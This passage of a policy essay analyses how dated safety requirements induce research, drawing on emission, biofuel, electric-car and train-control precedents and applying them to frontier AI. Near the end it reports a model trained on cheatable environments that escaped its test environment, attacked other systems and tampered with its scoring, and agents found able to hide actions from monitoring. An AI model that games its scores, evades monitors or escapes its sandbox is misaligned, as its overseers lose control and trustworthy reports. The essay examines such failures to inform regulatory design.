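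None of this would tell anybody what ASL-4 should contain. Anthropic had complete access to its own models and two and a half years, and it still concluded that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a threshold had been crossed or which safeguards would then be enough. A legislature would know less. Instead of listing safeguards, it could limit harmful actions to, say, 1 in 8,000 tasks, but it would still need a trustworthy way to measure the rate in models that may recognise a test. If no developer could meet the limit by the deadline, the legislature would have to stop the work or loosen the rule, a choice Anthropic avoided by rewriting its policy early. The legislature would be deciding for the whole industry, with every developer lobbying for the looser rule.

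## How firms invest against a dated requirement

A deadline leads to a new technique only if firms pay to look for one, and how much they pay depends largely on whether they believe it will be enforced. Suppose a developer that misses a safety threshold in 2032 can't sell its new model and loses $10 billion. Its planned work gives it a 30 per cent chance of meeting the threshold, and another $2 billion of research would raise that to 70 per cent. If enforcement is certain, the research saves the developer 0.4 × $10 billion, or $4 billion, on average. If the chance of enforcement is *q*, the average saving is $4 billion × *q*, which exceeds the cost of the research only when *q* is more than one half. A developer that puts *q* at 40 per cent will not do the research, however much the public would gain from it.

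Suppose instead that the regulator enforces the rule unless every developer fails, and then relaxes the threshold for all of them. Many regulators would do this, since the alternative is to halt the industry. A developer without rivals would then have no reason to do the research, because failure would cost it nothing. A developer with rivals loses its $10 billion only if it fails and at least one rival succeeds. The table gives the value of the research to one developer, assuming that its rivals do no extra research and that each developer succeeds or fails independently.

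| Developers in the industry | Chance that a rival succeeds | Saving from the research | Does it cover the $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 | No |
| 2 | 30% | $1.2 billion | No |
| 3 | 51% | $2.04 billion | Barely |
| 5 | 76% | $3.04 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 96% | $3.84 billion | Yes |

With two developers, whether each invests depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival does the research, it has a 70 per cent chance of success, and matching it saves 0.4 × 0.7 × $10 billion, or $2.8 billion. Either both or neither may therefore invest. They would prefer that neither did, since each would then expect to lose $2.1 billion, rather than the $4.1 billion (including the cost of the research) it would expect to lose if both invested. Three developers would also do better if none invested, but each could then gain slightly by investing, so they would need some agreement to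 stop one another from doing so.

Adding rivals no longer helps if every developer depends on the same discovery. If none of them does the extra research, they all succeed or fail together, so nobody is penalized for failing and nobody gains by going first.

### Why a firm might wait

A firm can also postpone the decision. Suppose the developer thinks enforcement is 60 per cent likely and will know in a year. Starting the research today has an expected value of 0.6 × $4 billion − $2 billion, or $0.4 billion. Waiting, and spending the money only if the rule survives, has an expected value of 0.6 × ($4 billion − $2 billion), or $1.2 billion. The developer will therefore wait, even though starting today would also be profitable. Starting now is better only if a year's delay would cut the developer's chance of success from 70 per cent to below about 57 per cent.

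Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, use this incentive to help explain why American fuel-economy standards, adopted in 1975, did more for efficiency than higher petrol prices did. They also blame short-sightedness among buyers and carmakers. A carmaker that doubts whether petrol will stay expensive has good reason to put off retooling a factory. A standard with a deadline removes much of that doubt, provided the carmaker expects the government to enforce it.

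Governments have good reason not to enforce a dated requirement as written once the date arrives. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, models a firm that can make an improvement *F* early, at a cost of *aF*², and a further improvement *H* at the last minute, at a cost of *bH*², where *b* is generally larger than *a*. The legislature sets the total improvement that is best for society. But if the government is free to change the standard at the deadline, it will require only as much last-minute work as is worth its cost, and that amount is the same whatever the firm did before. Early work therefore doesn't reduce the firm's last-minute costs, so the firm does none.

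Yet American carmakers did fit pollution controls in the 1970s, as Kleit points out. His explanation is that firms cannot be sure the government will act so sensibly. In his model a bureau always wants to enforce the standard, to please the legislators who oversee it, and the president may or may not be strong enough to overrule it. If *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance that he is, its early investment in the final round, as a share of the ideal amount, works out at

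(1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *b* is three times *a*, a firm that puts the chance of relief at 50 per cent (*p* = 0.5) will still make 80 per cent of the ideal investment. At *p* = 0.9, it will make about 31 per cent.

If a second round follows, a president who grants relief in the first shows that he can do it again. He therefore hesitates to excuse a small shortfall but will excuse a large one, so a firm will either comply in full or miss by a great deal. In Kleit's calculations, when the government cares about the next round almost as much as this one, the firm complies only if *p* is below roughly 0.43 to 0.55. That limit falls to between 0.15 and 0.20 if the government cares very little about the future, perhaps because of an election. Kleit concludes that governments may have to be less "reasonable" if they want such rules to work.

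The same incentive could affect AI developers. A developer whose model fails 1 time in 7,000 is unlikely to get relief from a limit of 1 in 8,000, because the regulator would expect it to close the gap. But if the whole industry is stuck at 1 in 1,000, the regulator will probably relax the limit.

### Hiding progress and advertising it

What firms discover also affects how strict the final rule will be. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models this problem for an industry that chooses its research jointly. According to a later summary by the economist Steven Puller, such an industry has a reason to underinvest if the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know what the industry could achieve. The regulator would learn from successful research that a strict standard is affordable, but would probably set a looser one if the research failed.

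Rivalry between firms can reverse this. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that announces a standard, observes what firms invent, and revises the standard before the firms compete for customers. The table gives the results of the paper's numerical example, in which a higher innovation score means more research.

| Industry | Does the regulator keep to its first standard? | Required cut in harm per unit | Innovation | Share of the possible public gain |
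|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A lone firm does no research if the regulator can change its mind. Two competing firms do nearly as much as they would if the regulator could not, because if one holds back, the other can invent something, prompt the regulator to set a tougher standard and raise its rival's costs. Whirlpool did roughly this with refrigerators when it invested heavily in efficient designs and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which annoyed its competitor Maytag.

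Puller describes how the oil company Unocal sought royalties from refiners that had to meet a California petrol standard. In June 1991 Unocal showed the state's air regulator that refiners could change certain properties of petrol fairly cheaply to reduce emissions. That November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not disclosed. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties. Other refiners sued to invalidate the patent and lost, and courts let Unocal charge infringers 5.75 cents a gallon. A regulator that uses a firm's research should ask whether the firm has patented it or applied to.

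The rivalry effect weakens when competitors can copy an invention. In Puller's example, innovation falls as more of each firm's technology leaks to the other, and stops once 80 per cent leaks. He warns that the results are sensitive to his choice of equations and numbers, so the 80 per cent figure is only illustrative. Leakage plausibly does reduce innovation, though, which is discouraging for safety research because laboratories publish much of it.

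### The 1970 car limits

The best-known test of these ideas is the US law of 1970, which required 90 per cent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 1975, and in oxides of nitrogen by 1976. Carmakers met looser interim limits in 1975, and Congress later postponed the full cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and the full cuts in carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Cars still became much cleaner. Manufacturers introduced a catalytic converter for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975 and one for all three pollutants in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

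Yao's picture of an industry acting as one had some basis in fact. In 1969 the federal government sued the carmakers and their trade association for colluding to keep clean technology off the market. The case was settled that year, so no court ruled on whether they had colluded. According to a chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement forbade them to exchange unpublished policy on pollution-control devices or to file joint statements with any agency that could set emission standards. In terms of the invented example, this made it harder for the firms to agree that nobody should go first.

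California had already used outside suppliers to avoid relying on the carmakers, according to *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), a critical history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group. In 1964 the state approved exhaust devices from several independent companies, and that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers had said they needed longer, but they met the date by modifying their own engines.

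After 1970 the carmakers worked on catalytic converters with suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard while pressing Congress and the courts for delay, according to Resilience, an environmental website. The law allowed a one-year suspension, and EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975 on whether to grant it. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* treats these hearings as a way for the agency to learn what firms could do. The applicants named in EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973) include General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, so even the firms that had invested most wanted relief. A firm can have good reason both to invest and to seek relief. In the invented example, a developer that has done the research still has a 30 per cent chance of failing, so guaranteed relief would be worth $3 billion to it.

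Chrysler seems to have held back while General Motors and Ford spent heavily on research and equipment. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, draw this contrast and, following Gerard and Lave, suggest that Chrysler may have done so because it didn't expect regulators to enforce the law. Congress had left EPA few administrative options. An agency whose only real sanction is to keep a major employer's cars off the market may struggle to convince that employer it will use the sanction.

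Yet the same lack of options may have made EPA more believable in another respect. Gerard and Lave, as reported in Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), argue that carmakers found the airbag rule easier to fight than the exhaust limits because the highway safety agency could postpone its own airbag deadline, whereas a long delay to the exhaust limits needed an act of Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso think this explanation gives too little weight to the technology. After producing a first converter or airbag, suppliers and carmakers still had to make it work in every car. The two cases differ in both politics and engineering, so they can't settle which mattered more.

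Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, searched US patents by keyword and category, read the abstracts, and found 2,098 successful applications from firms for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, began to fall in the middle of the decade, and then stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when California tightened its rules and Congress prepared to follow. The study compared each firm's patents with the strictness of the rules, allowing for the general level of invention in cars, and concludes that the limits induced innovation and made American firms more inventive relative to their foreign rivals.

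The timing fits that conclusion, but the patent series starts in 1970, so there are no earlier years for comparison. The study also measures strictness by the estimated cost of the emission equipment on each car, about $746 for the 90 per cent cut. That cost rises when firms fit a new device, so the measure partly reflects the innovation it is supposed to explain. It is also unclear why patenting fell in the mid-1970s, when the full limits were still years away. Firms may have eased off because they had found the catalyst, or because Congress kept moving the date.

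### The 2010 truck limits

In 2001 EPA limited oxides of nitrogen from new heavy truck engines to 0.20 grams per brake horsepower-hour (a unit of engine work), about 90 per cent below the previous limit. EPA phased in the limit from 2007 and applied it to every new engine from 2010. Sulphur in fuel damages the catalysts that clean exhaust, so the agency also ordered refiners to sell diesel with less sulphur. MECA, the trade association of emission-control suppliers, lists the engine and fuel requirements together in *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*.

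EPA expected truck makers to use an adsorber, a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides and periodically converts them to harmless nitrogen with a burst of extra fuel. The main alternative was selective catalytic reduction, which sprays a urea solution into the exhaust. EPA had doubts about it because truck stops would have to sell the solution and drivers would have to keep buying it. But nearly all heavy-truck makers chose selective catalytic reduction. The limit restricted emissions and let makers choose the device, so EPA did not have to change it when its forecast turned out wrong.

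Navistar, a large American manufacturer, tried to do without either. It fed more exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature so that less of the pollutant forms, and its customers would have no urea tank to fill. But its large engines still emitted about 0.5 grams, two and a half times the limit, and it could sell them only by using credits earned for cleaner engines in earlier years. By 2012 the credits were running out. EPA offered to let the company pay a penalty on each engine instead, but competitors that had met the limit sued, and a court struck down the offer that June because EPA had skipped public comment. Navistar announced a switch to urea the following month. It lost about $3 billion that financial year, although much of this was an accounting charge for tax.

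Navistar was in much the same position as a developer in the invented example that fails while its rivals succeed. EPA could hardly call the limit impossible when most of the industry was meeting it, and firms that had paid to comply had good reason to oppose relief. The credits gave Navistar two more years to try to make its method work, but they also let it put off abandoning a method that never worked.

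The case is weaker evidence that a deadline can produce a discovery. Power stations had used urea or ammonia to clean exhaust for decades, and European truck makers were selling urea systems by 2005. The technique was close to demonstrated when the American industry adopted it, so the deadline mostly had to force engineering work and the construction of a network of urea pumps.

### Making the date easier to plan for

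An early announcement helps only if the government can't shorten the notice. A 1977 law gave makers of heavy truck engines four model years' warning of any revised nitrogen oxide limit and three years before the next revision. EPA fell behind and in 1985 tried to bring in a limit for 1988. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Thomas* (1986), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the package but not that date. Firms will even accept stricter rules in exchange for predictability. According to Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, carmakers did so in the late 1990s, agreeing to limits beyond what federal law required because EPA offered them stability and brought its rules into line with California's.

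Interim milestones make it harder for a firm to do nothing and ask for relief at the end. The 1985 package limited soot from trucks to 0.60 grams in 1988, 0.25 in 1991 and 0.10 in 1994, and EPA expected engine makers to need trap-oxidizers only for the 1991 and 1994 limits. A firm that missed the 1988 limit would have shown, three years ahead, that it was unlikely to meet the 1991 limit. Milestones also let a regulator distinguish a firm that is trying and failing from one that has never started, information that Yao's regulator lacks.

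The D.C. Circuit also allowed averaging, which lets a manufacturer offset a dirtier family of engines with a cleaner one. The manufacturer can then try a new device on a few models before changing them all. NRDC objected that firms would use averaging to avoid the penalties Congress had set for dirty engines. The court thought averaging might leave air quality unchanged or make it worse, and left the choice to EPA.

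Credits for early compliance are more promising for AI than averaging, which would let a safe model offset a dangerous one. For instance, a developer that meets the 2032 limit in 2030 might earn an extra year before the next tightening applies to that model. Such a credit has value only while the rule is in force, so its holder has a reason to oppose relief from the rule. Like Navistar's credits, however, it would have to expire.

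A smaller penalty can also give a firm more reason to invest than a larger one if it is more likely to be enforced. In the invented example, the research is worth 0.4 × $6 billion, or $2.4 billion, if the regulator is certain to collect a $6 billion fee, but only $1.6 billion if the firm faces a $10 billion loss with a 40 per cent chance of enforcement.

If a rule allows several techniques, firms can still meet it when the regulator forecasts the wrong one, as they did with urea systems. Another example is the 1994 soot limit, which EPA based on trap-oxidizers although the best test on a truck had covered only 50,000 of the required 150,000 miles. Most truck makers eventually met the limit without traps by redesigning their engines, sometimes adding a simpler catalyst.

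Suppliers profit if the technique arrives. *Forcing Technological Change* finds that component makers were important sources of innovation in emission controls during the 1970s and that carmakers took the lead later. Suppliers can also tell a regulator things the regulated firms won't. When engine makers complained in 1985 that traps were not ready, EPA cited forecasts from Daimler-Benz, Volvo White and the suppliers' association that traps would be feasible by 1991. A company that sells a device will naturally be optimistic about it, so its forecast needs checking too, but its bias is the opposite of the regulated firms'.

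### Paying for the research instead

A government that doubts it would punish firms for failing could reward them for succeeding instead. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for this approach to AI. He is a law professor at the University of Alabama who thinks American politics currently leaves little room for mandates. He proposes a tax credit for safety research, a second credit for customers who buy certified systems, and preferential treatment in government purchasing for firms that lead on safety. One precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the subsidy changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel thinks AI companies also have the resources but put too little into safety. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of its computing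 power and gave it 1 to 2 per cent.

The invented example shows how such incentives work. A tax credit of 25 per cent cuts the cost of the research to $1.5 billion, so the developer will do it if it thinks enforcement more than 37.5 per cent likely. A purchase guarantee worth *G* billion dollars in profit to any developer that succeeds makes the research pay when

*q* > (5 − *G*) / 10.

At $3 billion, the developer will do the research if it thinks enforcement is at least 20 per cent likely, and above $5 billion it would do so without any rule. The guarantee costs the government nothing if everyone fails, whereas a tax credit pays for research whether or not it succeeds.

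Arbel thinks the hardest objection to the tax credit is that safety research is difficult to tell from ordinary development. Studies have found that many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is. He replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But without diverting anything, a developer could claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, and leave the research on hidden aims undone. Arbel and his co-author Mirit Eyal propose audits to prevent this. A purchase guarantee avoids part of the problem by paying for results, though officials must then write a test that a developer can pass only by being safe.

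He would also let developers patent safety methods and license them to everyone on fair terms. That would restore some of the reward that copying takes away in Puller's model. The Unocal case suggests the law should require firms to disclose their patents before a regulator relies on the method.

Evidence from power stations supports keeping a mandate alongside any subsidy. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that regulation, and the anticipation of it, did more than public research spending to stimulate invention in devices that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. This is only one technology, and an unusual one, because hardly any utility would have bought it without a legal duty. Much the same is true of AI safety techniques that customers don't notice.

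### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends that governments wait before writing new rules for AI. The centre, a research group that favours light regulation, argues that nobody yet knows how AI will develop, and that rules written too early will ban useful things and miss the real harms. A government that waits can still write a better rule later. In the meantime, it would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and collect evidence.

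Its model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Congress barred most rules on the safety of paying passengers until companies had flown enough to show what the rules should require, unless a serious incident happened first. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. The aviation regulator still licensed launches and protected people on the ground. The centre credits the policy with helping produce reusable rockets and private space stations.

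The precedent fits ordinary uses of AI better than catastrophic ones. Space passengers chose their risk, while people on the ground, who had not, remained protected. Waiting also worked because each flight produced safety data whether or not a rule was coming. Ordinary use of AI models will show which failures are common, but it won't show whether a reliable way to detect hidden aims is possible. Somebody has to pay for that research, and nobody will if developers wait for the government to decide while the government waits for evidence. Governments also find it hard to stop waiting. The 2004 law's bar on passenger safety rules was due to expire in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

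A government can avoid some of this without setting a limit now. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some circumstances the best policy is a credible threat to regulate that is not certain to be carried out. In the invented example, a threat that developers thought 55 per cent likely to be carried out would be enough. But it would be difficult to keep their estimate above 50 per cent for five years, through at least one presidential election.

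### What is different about AI developers

Little of the recent evidence about *q* would encourage a developer deciding today. The EU postponed its high-risk duties six days before they were due, and the EPA has repealed its 2032 carbon-capture limits. A developer could reasonably start with an estimate of *q* below one half, in which case a deadline alone would not justify the research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American frontier developers. In the first table, which assumes that firms' chances of success are independent, five rivals are enough to make the research pay even if the regulator would relax the rule when every firm fails. But frontier developers build similar models, hire one another's researchers and read one another's papers, so a method that fails at one may well fail at all. The table would then overstate the pressure on each firm. Such a small group could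 also collude easily. Developers need to share safety findings, but a regulator could follow the 1969 settlement by asking each of them separately and in confidence what it expects to achieve, and by refusing joint forecasts.

A developer that calls for strict rules may be both sincere and self-interested. If it is ahead on safety, a strict threshold costs its rivals more to meet. Regulators can use this self-interest, because the leader will show them what is achievable, but it may also steer them towards a threshold that suits its own method.

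AI development cycles last months, so a developer can put a finished safety method into its next training run. If the remaining work is engineering, the developer loses little by waiting a year, and it makes sense to wait until enforcement looks certain. If the work requires a discovery, the developer may lose a great deal by waiting, but it can't tell how much. Milestones every six or twelve months would suit the industry and reduce the temptation to wait. They would have to measure progress on the unsolved problem, or developers would pass them with known methods and reach the final date no better prepared.

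Fast revenue growth increases the sales a developer would lose by missing the threshold. If that loss grows from $10 billion to $30 billion, the research becomes worthwhile at any *q* above about 17 per cent. But the government would also give up more tax, jobs and national advantage by enforcing the rule, so *q* is likely to fall. A fixed fine is easy for the government to enforce but soon becomes too small to matter, whereas a penalty set as a share of revenue would grow with the developer's sales. Growth also makes safety research more expensive, since the research uses chips and engineers that could be earning money elsewhere.

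Some safety research earns back some or all of its cost. If the $2 billion programme also produced $1 billion of commercial value, for example by making a model more dependable, the developer would need *q* to be only 25 per cent. Similarly, the 1981 catalytic converter required electronic engine control, which helped carmakers clean the exhaust without giving up fuel economy or performance. Developers will therefore do the commercially valuable part of safety research with little prompting. They need a deadline as an incentive to do the rest, such as finding out whether a model conceals its aims from customers, who would keep paying for it even if it did.

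Research that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which complicates the rule. If the limit tightens as capability rises, a developer that succeeds at such research faces the next limit sooner. This is the ratchet in Puller's model, and it gives the developer a reason to report the capability gain late or not at all.

Outside suppliers could weaken these incentives, as catalyst makers did for cars, because a firm that sells only safety tools has no reason to hide progress. But Engelhard, a catalyst maker, could buy a car and test a converter on it, while a company developing tools to detect hidden aims in the most advanced models needs access to the models' internal workings. Developers guard these closely, and they are a target for theft. A government that wanted an independent supply industry would probably have to require secure access for approved firms well before the deadline.

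## What happens when the technique does not arrive

Governments have often had to decide what to do about firms that missed a deadline because the required technology came late. In the United States, EPA cut a fuel target every year, California weakened a quota for electric cars, and Congress postponed a deadline for train brakes.

### A fuel that hardly anyone could make

Most American ethanol comes from the starch in maize. Cellulosic biofuel comes from the fibrous parts of plants, such as straw and wood, whose sugars are much harder to extract. Pilot plants could extract these sugars by 2007, but nobody in the United States was selling the fuel in quantity. Congress still wrote 13 years of rising targets into that year's energy law, from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

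The law included an automatic waiver. Before each year began, EPA had to project how much cellulosic fuel the industry would make. If the projection fell below the target, EPA had to cut the requirement to the projected amount, and refiners and importers then had to buy only their share of that amount.

| Year | Target in the 2007 law (million gallons) | EPA's reduced requirement (million gallons) |
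|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 |

The 2022 requirement was about 4 per cent of the original target, and even that figure overstates the technique's progress. Producers made no qualifying fuel in 2010 or 2011 and only about 20,000 gallons in 2012. Most of the later growth came after EPA decided in 2014 to count gas collected from landfills. Companies built several large plants to make ethanol from straw and maize stalks, but most stopped production within a few years.

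Refiners could buy a credit from EPA in place of each missing gallon. The credit cost either $0.25 or $3.00 minus the wholesale price of a gallon of petrol, whichever was higher, adjusted for inflation. This limited what the mandate could cost, and the credit's price fell when petrol was expensive and biofuel could compete more easily without help. For 2011, refiners owed $1.13 a gallon even though nobody had made the fuel.

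The oil industry's trade association sued over the 2012 requirement. EPA had projected about 8.7 million gallons of cellulosic fuel after two years in which none was produced, and had said that it weighed the uncertainties with the aim of promoting growth in the industry. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit struck the requirement down. It held that the law called for a neutral prediction, so EPA could not choose a high one to encourage producers. The judges summed up EPA's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The court accepted that EPA may press an industry to innovate under other parts of the Clean Air Act, but in those cases the firms under pressure could develop the technology themselves, whereas refiners could do little to increase the supply of cellulosic fuel.

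A frontier AI rule would mostly avoid this defect, because developers do much of the safety research themselves. But the defect would remain in a requirement such as RAND's highest level of model weight security, which depends partly on governments and chip makers.

### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2 per cent of their sales in the state in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had shown an electric prototype, the Impact, that January, so the board had some reason to think such cars possible. But the production version, the EV1, could travel well under 100 miles on its original lead-acid batteries, and in 1995 a panel of experts told the board that better batteries would not be ready in commercial quantities by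 1998.

The board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 in March 1996 but kept the 10 per cent quota for 2003. In return, carmakers agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a trial and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationally. The board later let hybrids and very clean petrol cars fill most of the 2003 quota. Carmakers sued anyway, and a federal judge suspended the rule in 2002. The next year, the board revised the rule so that carmakers could meet its strictest part by building a total of about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008. GM had built just over 1,100 EV1 electric cars, which it leased but did not sell. It took them back and scrapped most of them. Plug-in cars did not reach a tenth of California's new-car sales until about 2021.

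Defenders of the quota say that it still advanced electric cars, and this claim has some merit. Carmakers spent heavily in the 1990s on motors, power electronics and nickel-metal hydride batteries, all of which hybrids later used. Alan Cocconi, who had designed the Impact's electronics, co-founded a company whose electric sports car inspired Tesla's first model. A later version of the quota also let carmakers that sold more electric cars than required sell credits to their rivals. Tesla earned about $68 million from these credits in the first quarter of 2013, when it reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million.

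But the quota did little for the battery that made modern electric cars practical. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells for camcorders in 1991, and demand from laptops and phones made them cheaper for years. GM had also built the Impact before the quota existed. The quota probably helped carmakers learn to make the rest of an electric car, and it sustained a small market until another industry supplied the battery. A rule for AI might similarly push developers to build monitoring and containment that would be useful alongside a later method of detecting hidden aims, but it is unclear which other industry would invent that method.

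### Trains that brake by themselves

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal while its driver was texting. It hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks Congress had passed a law requiring positive train control by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous chemicals. The equipment tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and brakes if the driver doesn't.

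Amtrak already used a version of this technique between Washington and Boston, so it was much closer to demonstrated than cellulosic fuel was. It still had to be made to work for about 40 railways that run trains over one another's tracks, on nearly 60,000 miles of line. The railways needed radio spectrum, compatible software and tens of thousands of antennas. The communications regulator held up the antennas for about a year while it worked out how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

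Most railways were far from ready by the autumn of 2015. They could not lawfully run the affected trains without the equipment after the deadline, so several large railways announced that they would stop carrying passengers and the chemicals. Two months before the deadline, Congress gave in and moved it to the end of 2018. It also let the railway regulator give individual companies until the end of 2020 if they had installed all the equipment, acquired their spectrum and passed other milestones. The whole required network had the system by the last week of 2020.

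During the delay, people died in accidents of the kind positive train control was meant to prevent. Two freight trains collided head-on near Panhandle, Texas, in June 2016, killing three crew members. In December 2017, an Amtrak train on the first day of a new route in Washington state took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at nearly 80. Three passengers died and more than 60 people were hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board found that positive train control would have prevented both accidents. Two more people died in South Carolina in February 2018 when an Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch into a parked freight train. The signals were off because workers were installing parts of the new system, so installing it sooner might not have saved them. Property damage in the three accidents exceeded $60 million.

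By the government's own figures, the delay still did little harm relative to the cost of the system. The railway regulator had estimated in 2010 that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as the accidents it would prevent. The US transport department then valued a life at about $10 million, which puts eight deaths at about $80 million. The system cost more than $10 billion. An AI regulator could not count on a similar result, since the harm from a single failure might exceed any savings from delay.

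### Who carries the risk

| Relief provision | Example | Who bears the risk if the technique is late | Effect on effort beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic waiver | Biofuel targets | The public, and investors who built early | Weak, since the duty shrinks to what firms achieve |
| Case-by-case extension | Railways, 2018 to 2020 | The public, until each extension ends | Strong if firms must show progress; otherwise it rewards lobbying |
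| Fee per unit of shortfall | Biofuel credits | Firms up to the fee, the public beyond it | Steady, because each improvement saves money |
| Weaker interim standard | 1975 car limits; California's credits for clean petrol cars | The public, for the gap between the two standards | Good for work within reach, weak for the rest |
| Ban until the standard is met | Railways, if Congress had not acted in 2015 | Firms, their workers and their customers | Strongest if firms believe it |

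In the earlier example, $2 billion of research raises a developer's chance of meeting the 2032 threshold from 30 to 70 per cent, and the developer loses $10 billion if it fails. The research is worth $4 billion to the developer if it is certain that the government will enforce a ban, but nothing if a waiver is automatic.

An extension can do better than the ban if only developers that have done the research can get one. If the rule is enforced, a developer that does nothing then expects to lose 0.7 × $10 billion, or $7 billion. One that does the research avoids that loss, because it either succeeds or gets the extension. The $2 billion of research is therefore worthwhile if the developer puts the chance of enforcement above about 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the ban. This assumes that the regulator can tell real research from spending for show. An inspector can't count progress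 towards an idea the way one could count the railways' antennas, and a developer might spend the money on work it never expected to succeed.

Unlike a ban, a fee rewards partial progress. Suppose that in 2031 the limit is one failure per 8,000 tasks, and a developer's models perform 64 million tasks and fail once per 4,000. They fail 16,000 times, 8,000 more than the limit allows. At $100,000 for each extra failure, the developer owes $800 million. If it cuts the failures to 12,000, it still exceeds the limit but owes $400 million less.

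The regulator has to estimate the failures from a test, so the fee depends partly on chance. This developer should expect 6 failures in 24,000 test tasks, but it has about a 15 per cent chance of having 3 or fewer and owing nothing, and about the same chance of having 9 or more and owing at least $1.6 billion. A fee also lets a developer pay to be unsafe, which may be tolerable for bad legal advice but not for help with a biological weapon.

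A weaker interim standard helps when firms fall only somewhat short of the original one, as in the diesel case. It would help less with detecting hidden aims in AI models, because a method that finds only poorly hidden aims may miss the ones that matter most.

A ban puts the whole burden on firms and their customers, so governments rarely keep to one when an entire industry misses the deadline. EPA was in a stronger position against Navistar because Navistar's rivals had complied, whereas hardly any railway was ready for the 2015 deadline. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect, and Anthropic removed a ban of this kind from its own policy before having to comply with it. The conditional extension looks like the best of the five for AI, provided that part of the work can be measured and that the extension also limits how dangerous the models may become while it lasts.

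### Failures particular to AI

AI models grow more capable while a safeguard is late, whereas a train without automatic brakes was about as dangerous in 2020 as in 2015. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for hacking in February 2026. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company's next flagship, Astra, was "Critical", the top level, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A one-year waiver granted in February would still have had five months to run. The best countermeasure is to limit a waiver to models no more capable than those the developer had when it applied. That requires a measure of capability that keeps working as models improve. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had to write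 a new version with more recent flaws, partly because it suspected that the old ones had leaked into training.

Developers may also learn to pass the safety test without making the model safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides evidence that training on flawed tests can do real damage. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments, sets of tasks with automatic scoring, in which a model could score highly by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. A law that made billions of dollars of sales depend on a score would push developers to pursue the score in much the same way. Regulators could have outsiders write and run secret tests, and withdraw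 approval if a model later misbehaved in use, but the outsiders need deep access and time to follow up. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

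Firms that know when a standard takes effect have an incentive to sell more products before that date. Many American haulage companies bought trucks in 2006, before stricter engine limits took effect, and sales of the heaviest trucks fell by nearly half the next year, though a weaker economy contributed. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, because no AI law has yet set a limit strict enough to make developers rush to release models before it applies. The EU does create this incentive by exempting systems sold before its high-risk duties begin. A legislature could remove most of the incentive by applying the limit to every model still in use on the start date, regardless of when it was released. This would disrupt customers who had built products on older models, and it could not be enforced on copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

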